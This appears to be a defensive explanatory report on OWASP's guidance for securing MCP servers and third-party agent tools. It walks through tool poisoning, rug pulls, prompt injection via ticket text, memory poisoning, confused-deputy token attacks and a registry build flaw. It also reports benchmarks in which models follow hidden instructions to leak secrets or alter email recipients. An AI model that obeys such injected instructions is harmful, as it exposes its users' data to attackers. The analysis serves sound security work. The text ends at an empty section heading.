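# OWASP guidance on Model Context Protocol servers and third-party agent tools

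## What MCP servers do and why OWASP began writing about them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024. A developer writes a small program, called a server, that provides access to something like a database or a ticketing system, and any application that supports MCP can use it. Much of MCP's appeal is that people can use servers written by others, but this also creates much of the risk, because the application's language model reads text from the server and acts on it, often with the user's permissions.

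The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a volunteer community of security practitioners, has published two guides to that risk, one for organisations that use other people's servers (November 2025) and one for developers who build servers (February 2026). The project's December 2025 list of the ten main risks in agentic applications also has an entry on the supply chain, ASI04. An agentic application, or agent, is one in which the model decides which tools to call and in what order.

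MCP spread fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits, the code libraries used to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. A year earlier, the monthly figure was a little over 90 million. Downloads measure use only loosely, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) reported 10,000 active servers in December 2025. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study that collected 64,611 unique servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to analyse. The two server counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate because one counts active servers and the other counts unique ones.

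Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up together. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, and leaves technical direction to MCP's maintainers. Under the project's governance rules, two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, and a group of core maintainers votes on changes to the specification. Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat.

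### One request from start to finish

When an employee asks an AI assistant which bug reports are still open in the company's code repository, the assistant's application acts as the host. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client connects only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that no server should be able to read it or see into another server.

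A client sends a `tools/list` request to learn what a server offers. Until July 2026, it had to complete a handshake first. The client sent an `initialize` message, waited for the server's capabilities and confirmed, and a remote server could then issue a session number for the client to attach to everything that followed (Granados, 2026). The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can still learn the server's capabilities beforehand with an optional `server/discover` call.

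The server answers with a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the parameters it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `get_weather`, which has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one parameter, a city name or zip code. The host adds these entries and the employee's question to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then uses the descriptions to pick a tool, such as `search_issues`, and fills in the arguments, without a programmer having connected that question to that tool in advance.

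The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse the call. To read a private repository, the server needs a credential, often an OAuth access token. OAuth is a common web standard that lets a user give a program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. The server queries the repository and returns the results as text. The host adds that text to the model's context, and the model either answers the employee or calls another tool.

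These messages mean the same thing wherever the server runs. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard ways to carry them, which correspond roughly to local and remote servers. The client starts a local server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges lines of text with it over standard input and output (stdio). A remote server has a web address and receives each message as an HTTP request.

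Local and remote servers pose very different security risks. A local server runs with the same privileges as the client. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security guidance, without a sandbox, a hostile start-up command in a configuration file or a malicious payload inside the server can run any command those privileges allow. A remote server keeps its code off the user's machine, but its operator receives whatever arguments the model sends and can replace the code at any time.

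### Why a server is not an ordinary API

An ordinary application programming interface (API) also lets one program call another, but a programmer reads its documentation before writing code that makes fixed calls. A misleading sentence in the documentation may waste the programmer's time, but it cannot redirect the finished program. An MCP tool description goes into the model's input while the system is running, and models cannot reliably tell a description from an instruction. In the slides for *All about MCP Security*, a September 2025 presentation, Rico Komenda, a security consultant who contributes to OWASP's AI projects, asked the audience whether they treated a new server like a library import or like a stranger's USB stick.

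The tools can also change after someone has approved them. The specification allows a server's tool list to vary over time, and a server that supports change notices should send one to any client that has subscribed. The notice goes to the client software, so the user may never see it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or data access without a fresh approval. Since July 2026 the specification has forbidden servers to change their tool list as a side effect of earlier requests, but an attacker has no reason to follow that rule.

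A user of the GitHub server that the NSA examined gave it blanket access, so its tools could read and write across both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private code somewhere public using access the user had granted. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the NSA found that many implementations leave out authentication. The agency also quotes the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

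One of the NSA's objections in May 2026 was that MCP reverses the usual pattern, in which clients send requests and servers respond. That objection has less force since the July revision, under which servers no longer initiate requests and can request more input only in reply to a call.

### The attacks and their names

The NSA describes a demonstration with WhatsApp that combines several attacks. A user's assistant was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server presented a harmless instruction at installation but switched to a malicious one after its second use. The assistant then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or asking for approval. The attack worked without a flaw in the WhatsApp server because the model had access to both servers' tools.

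Tool poisoning is hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or other metadata, as the researchers did. A rug pull is a change that makes a tool harmful after review and approval, such as the switch after the second use. The two often occur together, but a tool can be poisoned from the start, and a rug pull can change only the code and leave the description alone.

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. That text can come from nearly anywhere. In the bug-report example, a stranger might file a report containing an instruction to paste a private file into a public comment. Reviewing the server before installation would not prevent this attack, because the server and its tool descriptions are harmless and the malicious text arrives in the tool's result.

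Memory poisoning lasts longer because it plants false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later relies on. An attacker's email might lead an assistant to save a note that a supplier has a new bank account. Weeks later, in another conversation where the email is no longer in view, the assistant reads its note and prepares a payment to the attacker.

Tool interference is harm that arises when tools, often from different servers, affect one another's use in the same agent. The WhatsApp demonstration is a deliberate case, but interference can also be accidental. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and an agent may send a confidential query meant for an internal archive to an outside company. The specification advises hosts to put a server identifier in front of each tool name, and warns against using the server's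 self-declared name as that identifier, since two servers may declare the same one. MCP's architecture keeps the servers' connections apart, but this isolation is of limited help because the servers' tool descriptions and results still enter the same model context.

"Confused deputy" is an older computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The MCP project's security guidance describes a case in which a proxy server stands between many clients and an outside service such as a file store.

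1. The proxy uses one fixed identity with the file store, whichever client is asking. When a user first approves access, the store's login system leaves a cookie in the browser that records consent for that identity.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a return address under the attacker's control, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks. The login system finds the cookie, skips the consent screen, and the authorisation code travels to the attacker's address.
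4. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and reaches the files as that user.

The proxy let an unknown party use the authority the user had given it. The guidance therefore requires proxies to obtain consent separately for each client. It also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's access token to another service instead of obtaining its own limited token. The receiving service may rely on a token check that the server never made, and its logs may name the wrong caller.

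### OWASP's first response

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. Its GenAI Security Project covers generative AI and includes the Agentic Security Initiative, which covers agents. The initiative's page, *Agentic AI Security Initiative*, lists seven workstream leads and eleven expert reviewers. The reviewers' employers include Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle, Zalando, the Alan Turing Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also include sellers of security products, such as Zenity and Exabeam, which is a possible conflict of interest because the initiative also publishes a survey of security vendors' offerings.

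Volunteers write the documents and experts in the field review them. The initiative coordinates its work through Slack and invites contributors from all backgrounds. Following the guidance is voluntary, since OWASP is not a regulator. The project's members present this informality as an advantage because formal standards take time.

They applied that reasoning to MCP in April 2025, five months after the protocol's release. *Securing AI's New Frontier*, a blog post by Idan Habler of Intuit, Vineeth Sai Narajala of Amazon Web Services and colleagues, condenses a research paper by Habler and Narajala. The post says that an earlier OWASP document on agentic threats already covered many of the dangers, but that MCP was gaining momentum too quickly for the specifics to wait for the next release cycle. It lists tool poisoning, leaks of sensitive data, covert command channels through compromised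 components, and the abuse of weak authentication. Its remedies are mostly established security practices applied to MCP, such as short-lived credentials for a single task, a fresh authorisation check on every request, and central logs of tool calls. Screening tool descriptions and watching for odd tool behaviour are more particular to MCP.

Habler and colleagues offer three ways to deploy the components:

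| Pattern | How it works | Where the authors recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated security zone | All MCP components sit in a tightly restricted part of the network | High-security settings such as finance |
| API gateway | Servers sit behind the gateway that already filters the organisation's API traffic | Organisations with mature API management |
| Containerised microservices | Components run in containers on a platform such as Kubernetes and use its built-in security features | Cloud-native organisations |

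A restricted zone or a container limits how far a misled agent can reach, but it does not stop a poisoned description from misleading the model. A gateway helps with that only if it inspects the text passing through. All three patterns also suit organisations that run their own servers, since an organisation cannot move a supplier's remote server into its own network zone. The post covers the duties of self-hosting at length, but its advice on third-party tools is little more than that thorough assessment is essential. OWASP published a guide on that subject seven months later.

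The main publications from the initiative since then, with the April post for reference, are these:

- April 2025: *Securing AI's New Frontier*, the blog post on MCP security.
- November 2025: *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers*, version 1.0.
- December 2025: *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which contains ASI04.
- February 2026: *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development*.
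- Second quarter of 2026: an edition of the *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI*, the survey of vendors' offerings.
- By late August 2026: *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, and a document that maps the Top 10 to AIUC-1, a separate set of requirements.

Both MCP guides came out before the July 2026 revision removed the handshake and sessions, so readers need to check the guides' technical details against the current specification. They will need to repeat this check because the MCP maintainers now plan a new version every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

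## The 2025 guide to using third-party MCP servers

OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers*, published on 4 November 2025, is a cheat sheet for organisations that connect their agents to servers someone else wrote or runs. It covers a subject that the April blog post mostly skipped. OWASP's summary names four risks: tool poisoning, prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool interference. It lists secure server discovery, authentication, authorisation, client sandboxing and governance workflows as controls, and emphasises least privilege and human oversight.

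*MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, a December 2025 trade-press feature in SC Media, reduces the guide to three principles: understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate what it does, and monitor it while it runs. SC Media produced the feature in partnership with the OWASP project and lists it under the project team's name, so it is closer to OWASP's own account than to an outside review.

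The list of controls is long because the four risks arise at different times, from when an agent loads a poisoned description to when it later uses a false memory. OWASP's summary includes no control specific to memory, so an organisation has to rely on the general controls to limit what an agent can do with a false memory.

### Finding and checking a server

Secure discovery is meant to keep people from installing impostor servers. The official MCP registry checks who publishes each entry. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), publishers log in through GitHub, and those who want a name based on a web domain must also prove they control the domain by adding a record to its settings. The registry stores only descriptive data, while package sites such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub host the code. A verified name therefore identifies the server's publisher but doesn't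 show that the code is safe.

Other public registries check less. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that attackers could hijack some servers listed on several of them, including mcp.so and MCP Market. Some server owners had also misread a configuration template and pasted their own GitHub tokens into their public listings, and at least one of those tokens still worked.

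Someone then has to examine the server itself. *Hunt Them All*, an analysis of more than 19,000 server repositories by the security vendor Trend Micro, estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% contain exploitable flaws. Most of the confirmed flaws were familiar coding errors such as SQL injection. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that the company's AI search identified were exploitable, so a team that relies on such a tool should expect mostly false alarms.

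Ready-made security scores have the same problem. In the July 2026 study, existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, and the study called their signals unreliable. Schipper compares that result with his own scanner's, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He advises treating a score as a reason to look more closely, and points out that scanners almost never disclose that nobody has read the source code.

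Scanning tool descriptions for hidden instructions is a narrower task, and it works only partly. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) built a scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they mentioned another tool by name. The attacks it missed included instructions written in another language, phrased as policy statements, or placed in a tool's results instead of its description.

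### The Smithery.ai flaw

Smithery.ai is a registry that also hosts servers. A developer submits a code repository, and Smithery builds it into a container image and runs it for anyone who wants to connect. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a security company, found that a malicious submission could take over the other servers on the platform:

1. Each repository contains a configuration file that specifies which folder to build from. Smithery accepted any path, even one outside the repository, a type of flaw known as path traversal.
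2. The researchers submitted a server with a path that pointed one level up, to the home folder of the account that ran the builds. Their build instructions copied the folder's contents and sent them to the researchers.
3. The folder contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery ran its servers. The build process needed the token to store container images, but the token also gave control over running machines.
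4. With the token, the researchers could list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and run commands on them with full administrator rights. They recorded the traffic to one server and found a client's API key in it.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, although the SC Media feature describes it as one of two incidents in which "attackers gained access to sensitive systems."

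Less than seven weeks before the discovery, Invariant Labs' *Announcing our partnership with Smithery* (2025) had reported that the company's MCP-Scan tool checked every server on the platform and that each server's page showed the results. Those scans examined the servers, but the flaw was in the system that built them, so a customer could have read a server's source code, seen a clean scan and still lost an API key.

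A review of a hosted server therefore has to cover the host, including who builds the image, which credentials the build system holds, and how quickly customers can replace their own keys. An organisation can avoid depending on a host by running the server itself, but then it also has to install security fixes. The type of credential matters too, because a thief can use a stolen long-lived key for longer than a token that expires within the hour. GitGuardian found that most servers used static, long-lived keys to reach outside services.

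### Limiting what a server and an agent can reach

Authentication establishes who is calling a server, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that each employee sign in through the organisation's own identity system. The server can then act with that employee's rights, and the logs show who made a request. With a shared account, everyone who uses the assistant gets the same access. Not every server will support individual sign-in well. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may lag behind the specification.

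Least privilege means granting only the rights a task needs. It reduces the damage from all four risks because a misled agent can misuse only the access it has. But an assistant that is allowed to read customers' emails and send replies can still send one customer's email to another.

Client sandboxing similarly limits what the software can reach, such as files and network addresses. In one test attack from *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a poisoned tool description includes an instruction to read a configuration file in the user's home folder before using the tool, along with a claim that the tool won't work otherwise. If the sandbox blocks the home folder, the model may follow the instruction but won't be able to read the file.

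The SC Media feature recommends limits on network access in its discussion of a malicious package that secretly forwarded its users' emails. Such a package fails if it cannot contact the attacker's address. These limits don't help against a dishonest operator of a remote server, because the agent has to send data to that operator for the tool to work.

A sandbox does not keep poisoned descriptions out of the model's context or separate one server's tools from another's there. Checking for duplicate tool names prevents some of the resulting interference. Pydantic AI, one of the agent frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses to load two tools with the same name, and this alone blocked 14 of their 45 scenarios.

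### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise poisoned tool descriptions and refuse to follow them, using 45 real MCP servers, 353 of their tools and 1,348 malicious test cases. In each case, the researchers added a poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones and gave the model a harmless request. An attack counted as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the instruction hidden in the poisoned tool's description, for example by reading a private key before creating a file. The model never had to call the poisoned tool, so blocking calls to it would not have stopped the attack.

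Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explicit refusal, at less than 3%. Most of the attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction, not because it identified a threat.

The attacks that worked best changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger reasoning could make a model more vulnerable. Qwen3-8b, a small model, followed the attacks in 41.8% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 14.0% with it off.

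These models are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026 with 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups, made up of eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface. They also let the tools run. Each agent had access to a folder with a planted secret, a legitimate server with file and web tools, and a malicious server. A separate machine-readable log recorded any request that reached the attacker's address. Overall, 22.9% of the valid runs ended in a successful attack, but the models differed enormously:

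| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, but that figure understates the danger. In 1,067 other cases, the agent made the requested call to a tool on the malicious server, which the researchers had built to record the call without passing anything on. A real attacker running that server would already have received whatever the call contained.

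The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the twelve deliberately checked tool descriptions. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems of this kind to four organisations responsible for agent software, all four declined to treat them as flaws. One, deepset, replied that users should vet third-party MCP servers as they would any other outside API. In practice, the organisations that OWASP's guide addresses have to do this vetting themselves.

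The newest Claude models resisted attacks far better than older ones, but some of the apparent progress between the two studies may come from differences in the tests. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in the 2025 test and only 3.6% in the 2026 test, and the two teams used different attacks and counted success differently. Shaikh and Montaruli also drew their scenarios from published techniques, which the models may have encountered in training, whereas an attacker can write new ones.

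Tests of tools offered by web pages give another reason for caution. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two older models. Attacks that relied on a tool's wording succeeded somewhat less often on average against the newer models, though one still worked 59% of the time. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases, about as often as against the older models.

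A model that resists prompt injection is worth choosing, but an organisation should set its other controls as if the model will sometimes follow injected instructions. A model can identify an instruction as a prompt injection and still carry it out, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failures in the 2026 test.

### Human oversight and the approval workflow

With human oversight, the host asks a person to approve a sensitive action before it runs. This can catch the altered email recipient if the request shows the full address and the person reads it. But the person sees only the proposed call, not the description that prompted it.

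In a governance workflow, specialists make some of these decisions before anyone uses the server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a version in which administrators keep a private registry of approved servers and block direct installation from public sources. They pin each server to the version they reviewed, run it in a container on central infrastructure, and repeat the whole review before every update.

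Pinning is a defence against rug pulls. It matters because MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that an approved tool has not changed, as *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes. A pinned local copy would not pick up a harmful change unless it loads code from elsewhere while running. With a remote server, the operator decides which version runs.

Strict review delays security fixes along with everything else, and employees who find it too slow may install servers on their own. A separate OWASP project, the MCP Top 10, lists these "shadow" servers as a risk of their own and notes that they often have default passwords and loose settings. An approval workflow can't protect against servers the organisation doesn't know about, so the organisation also needs a way to look for them.

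### An illustration: a ticket-tracking server

Suppose a company's support team wants its AI assistant to search, read and answer customer tickets through a third-party server. The team's request lists the data involved, the people who will use the server and a manager who will be responsible for it. The security team finds three servers with nearly identical names in public registries. It chooses the one that the official registry has linked to the developer's web domain.

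The reviewers read the code and find nine tools, of which the team needs three: `search_tickets`, `read_ticket` and `add_comment`. They configure the host to hide the other six from the model, including `delete_project`. A scanner flags one description because it contains an instruction to use `read_ticket` for the full text, and the reviewers judge this harmless. They record the version number and a hash of each description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The developer offers a hosted version, but the company runs the server in its own container so that no outside server holds its credentials.

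An administrator then creates a credential that covers only the support project, allows reading and commenting, and expires after an hour. The container cannot open employees' files and can contact only the ticket system.

Two weeks later, someone files a ticket instructing the assistant to find other customers' tickets that mention passwords and paste them into the reply. The sandbox doesn't help, because the assistant would be using permitted tools to contact a permitted address. The limited credential does keep the assistant out of the engineering and payroll projects. The company also requires an employee to approve every comment that a customer will see, and the employee notices other people's tickets in the draft. Monitoring could also catch the attack, since the assistant normally reads about five tickets per request and has just read 400.

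After three months the developer releases an update. The company stays on the old version while the reviewers compare the two. They find that the new description of `search_tickets` contains an instruction for the model to include the customer's account number in every search. The developer may have been carelessly trying to improve the results or trying to collect data, so the reviewers hold the update and ask the developer about the change.

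If the company had chosen the hosted version, the developer could have made this change overnight without a new version number. The host could have detected it only by comparing the hashes each time it fetched the tool list. Hashes of the descriptions also wouldn't reveal new code if the descriptions stayed the same. In that case, the company would depend on its logs and the limits on the credential.

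## The 2026 guide to building MCP servers

The company in the ticket example could review a server's code and limit its credential, but it could not repair a badly designed server. On 16 February 2026, OWASP published a second guide, *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026), for the software architects, platform engineers and development teams who can fix a server's design. OWASP argues that MCP servers need separate guidance because they act with permissions delegated by users, load tools dynamically and chain calls together, so a single flaw can do more damage than in an ordinary API.

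The guide covers six classes of vulnerability. Two are tool poisoning and rug pulls, and the other four are older problems:

- **Code injection:** the server passes text from the model straight into a system command.
- **Credential leakage:** the server keeps tokens or keys where others can read them.
- **Excessive permissions:** a tool has more access than its job needs.
- **Insufficient isolation:** one customer's data reaches another, or users who share a service account can act as one another.

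Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, an analysis by a company that sells compliance services, sets out the recommendations in eight areas:

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Use stdio for local servers and encrypted connections for remote ones; keep users and sessions apart |
| Tool design | Sign tool manifests; approve every new or changed tool; check that descriptions match behaviour |
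| Data validation and resources | Define a schema for all inputs and outputs; set size limits and quotas |
| Prompt injection | Accept only structured tool calls; ask a person to approve high-risk actions; have a separate model session judge calls against a policy |
| Authentication and authorisation | Use OAuth 2.1 for remote servers; issue tokens that last minutes; never forward a client's token |
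| Deployment and updates | Keep secrets in a vault; run in a hardened container without administrator rights; pin dependencies |
| Governance | Require peer review; log every action; give each agent its own identity |
| Continuous validation | Scan code before release and monitor the running server |

Much of this is standard practice for any web service, but many MCP developers don't follow it. Bastion's analysis of popular servers found that 48% recommend keeping credentials in plaintext configuration files or environment variables, both of which OWASP rules out.

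Schema validation helps most with code injection, because the server can reject an argument that has the wrong type or contains shell commands. It helps much less with prompt injection, which can change an email's recipient to an attacker's address that still passes validation. Changing a detail like this was the most successful kind of attack in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The guide ends with a five-point minimum for any server:

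1. Strong identity checks and central enforcement of policy.
2. Strict isolation between users, with cleanup and resource limits.
3. Signed, pinned and approved tools.
4. Schema validation of every message.
5. Hardened deployment, with logging and continuous oversight.

FlowHunt, which offers security audits, turns these points into fifteen checks in its *MCP Security Checklist* and suggests a test for each. It would block a launch over any failure under the first two points and allow a documented delay for the rest.

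### Token delegation

A server often has to call another service on a user's behalf. Suppose an employee's assistant uses an MCP server to read documents in a company file store. With token passthrough, the server becomes a confused deputy as follows:

1. The employee signs in, and the client receives a token that allows its holder to read, edit and delete the employee's files. The client sends this token to the MCP server.
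2. The server forwards the token to the file store with each request. The file store sees a valid token for the employee and cannot tell that the server is calling.
3. The assistant opens a document in which an outsider has hidden an instruction to delete a folder. The model calls the server's delete tool.
4. The server forwards the token again, and the file store deletes the folder. The outsider had no rights there, but the server used the employee's rights for them.

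OWASP recommends token delegation under RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another:

1. The client sends a token that is valid only for the MCP server. On every call, the server checks who issued the token, whom it is meant for, when it expires and what it permits.
2. The server presents that token to the organisation's authorisation service and requests a new one for the file store, with read access only.
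3. The authorisation service checks that this server may act for this employee. It then issues a token that lasts a few minutes and identifies the server as acting for the employee.
4. The file store can apply its rules to both of them and record both in its log. If the model now tries to delete the folder, the file store refuses.

The narrow permission provides the protection in the last step. A server that always requests full access will get a properly delegated token and can still use it to delete the folder.

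Descope's *MCP Server Security Best Practices*, a vendor's comparison, credits OWASP with advice on auditing and revocation that the MCP specification lacks. Bastion warns that proper delegation takes considerable investment.

### Signed manifests and version pinning

A tool's manifest contains its description, parameter schema, version and permissions. Signing and pinning together expose a rug pull in the manifest:

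1. A reviewer approves version 1.4 of a tool. Software computes a hash of the whole manifest and signs it with the reviewer's private key.
2. An administrator pins the tool to version 1.4.
3. Whenever the server loads the tool, it computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. If someone has changed even one character of the description, the check fails and the server refuses to load the tool.
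5. If the developer releases a correctly signed version 1.5, the pin keeps version 1.4 in use until a reviewer approves the update.

Signing alone would not stop the fifth case, because a developer who turns hostile or an attacker who steals the signing key can produce valid signatures. An attacker can also get past pinning alone, which relies on a version number, by editing the text and leaving the number unchanged.

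A signature shows who approved a manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but a reviewer who misses a poisoned description will still sign the manifest. The manifest doesn't include the tool's code, so the developer has to sign and pin that as well.

In FlowHunt's version, the server verifies its own tools. This protects an honest developer from someone who tampers with the files, but it doesn't protect a customer from a dishonest developer, who can skip the check. To protect the customer, the customer's client would have to verify the signature using a key it already trusts.

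Bastion objected in February that MCP has no native signing mechanism, so developers must build their own. That still appears to be true after the July revision. On 21 August, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed signing tool definitions in a separate layer, leaving the core protocol unchanged. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard. OWASP's minimum checklist therefore includes signed tools before most developers have a ready-made way to provide them. For now, a formal approval process and stored hashes, as in the ticket example, are more realistic.

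### Keeping users' data apart

A remote server may handle hundreds of people at once in a single running program, and it can leak one person's data to another without any attacker. Suppose two customers of an accounting service ask for "unpaid invoices" a minute apart. To save time, the server stores the first customer's results under the query text alone. When the second customer sends the same query, the server returns the first customer's invoices.

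Isolation prevents this by tying all stored data to its owner:

1. The server identifies the user from a validated token. A session number alone is not enough, because anyone who obtains the number could use it.
2. It labels each stored result with that user's identity as well as the query, so the second customer's request finds no match.
3. It adds the same identity to its database queries, so that a mistake in the stored results does not also open up the database.
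4. When the work ends, it deletes temporary files and cached tokens, clears its memory and closes its connections. It must also do this after a crash or a dropped connection, or the next user may inherit what is left.

FlowHunt suggests running two sessions at once under different identities and trying to read one user's data from the other. It also suggests cutting a connection abruptly and checking for leftover files.

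*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry-backed Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that a flaw in tenant isolation at Asana, a maker of project-management software, mixed data between organisations in May 2025. The flaw affected up to 1,000 organisations, according to the paper.

The July 2026 revision of MCP complicates the advice on cleanup because it removed the protocol's sessions. A server that keeps data between calls can no longer delete that data when an MCP session ends, so the developer has to set another rule, such as deleting a user's data ten minutes after their last request. The rest of the advice still applies, since data can leak through a shared cache or database without any session.

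### How much a person can approve

OWASP recommends human approval for high-risk actions. A server can request it through elicitation, an MCP feature for asking the user for input. Bastion objects that an assistant becomes unusable if every database query needs approval, and that the guide does not explain how to decide which actions do. It proposes three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What the user sees |
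|---|---|---|
| No approval | Reading data that is not sensitive | Nothing |
| Soft confirmation | Writing or changing data | The planned change, with a chance to cancel |
| Hard approval | Deleting data, sending messages outside the organisation, reading sensitive data | A request that the user must approve |

Suppose a support assistant reads five tickets and drafts one reply. If every call needs approval, the user gets six requests, while under the tiers the user gets one, for the reply. But if the company classes its tickets as sensitive, all five reads move into the top tier and the user gets six requests again. That company might do better to let the assistant read one customer's tickets freely and require approval when it opens another customer's.

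People are also more likely to read approval requests when there are fewer of them. CoSAI warns that frequent requests train people to approve without looking, and that many hosts let users turn the requests off. It suggests locking that setting or having the server ask for confirmation itself. The second option works only if the server is trustworthy.

The organisation should assign the tiers itself, because a malicious server could label a tool that sends data out as read-only. The MCP specification tells clients not to trust such labels from untrusted servers. Tiers also miss harm that builds up over several steps, because a harmless-looking read can bring in an instruction that corrupts a later write.

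OWASP also suggests having a separate model session judge each call against a written policy, which avoids reviewer fatigue. The session's context excludes most of the text that may have misled the first model, but an attacker can still try to place instructions in the call's arguments, which the judge reads.

### The AttestMCP experiment

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested whether changes to MCP itself could stop attacks. Maloyan and Namiot first compared agents that used tools through MCP with agents that called equivalent tools directly. They used 847 attack scenarios, 710 adapted from two existing prompt injection tests and 137 they wrote themselves. They used five servers and three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it.

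They then added an extension called AttestMCP, which makes four main changes:

- An outside authority, such as a platform vendor, issues each server a signed certificate that lists its permitted capabilities.
- Each message carries a code that proves its origin and integrity, plus a timestamp and a single-use number that prevent an attacker from sending it again.
- The client labels text that a server submits to the model, so it can't pass as the user's own.
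- The user must approve any flow of data from one server to another.

The reported success rates fell sharply:

| Attack | MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread between servers | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts that a server submits to the model | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

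The overall figures don't fit the rows above them. Any mix of the four attack types that averages 52.8% in the first column averages at least 13.8% in the second. So either the two totals weight the attacks differently or one of the numbers is wrong.

A bigger concern is that the 8.7% for attacks between servers may not come from AttestMCP's default setting. In a separate test of isolation, Maloyan and Namiot report the same rate for a strict setting that blocks all data flow between servers. Agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks under that setting, compared with 94.2% under ordinary MCP. The default, which is to ask the user, allowed 31.7% of attacks in the isolation test and let agents complete 87.4% of tasks. If the 8.7% comes from the strict setting, the headline result combines that setting's security with the default's usability.

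Maloyan and Namiot assume that users read each request carefully, and they did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP. The models date from 2024, and the July 2026 revision changed how servers can send requests to the client. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much the signatures contributed. A signature doesn't make a message harmless, and the labels and isolation may account for most of the improvement. The 12.4% is best read as a result under favourable conditions.

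In another of their measurements, attacks with one compromised server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. An organisation can act on this by connecting each agent to as few servers as its task needs.

### Where the NSA and CoSAI differ from OWASP

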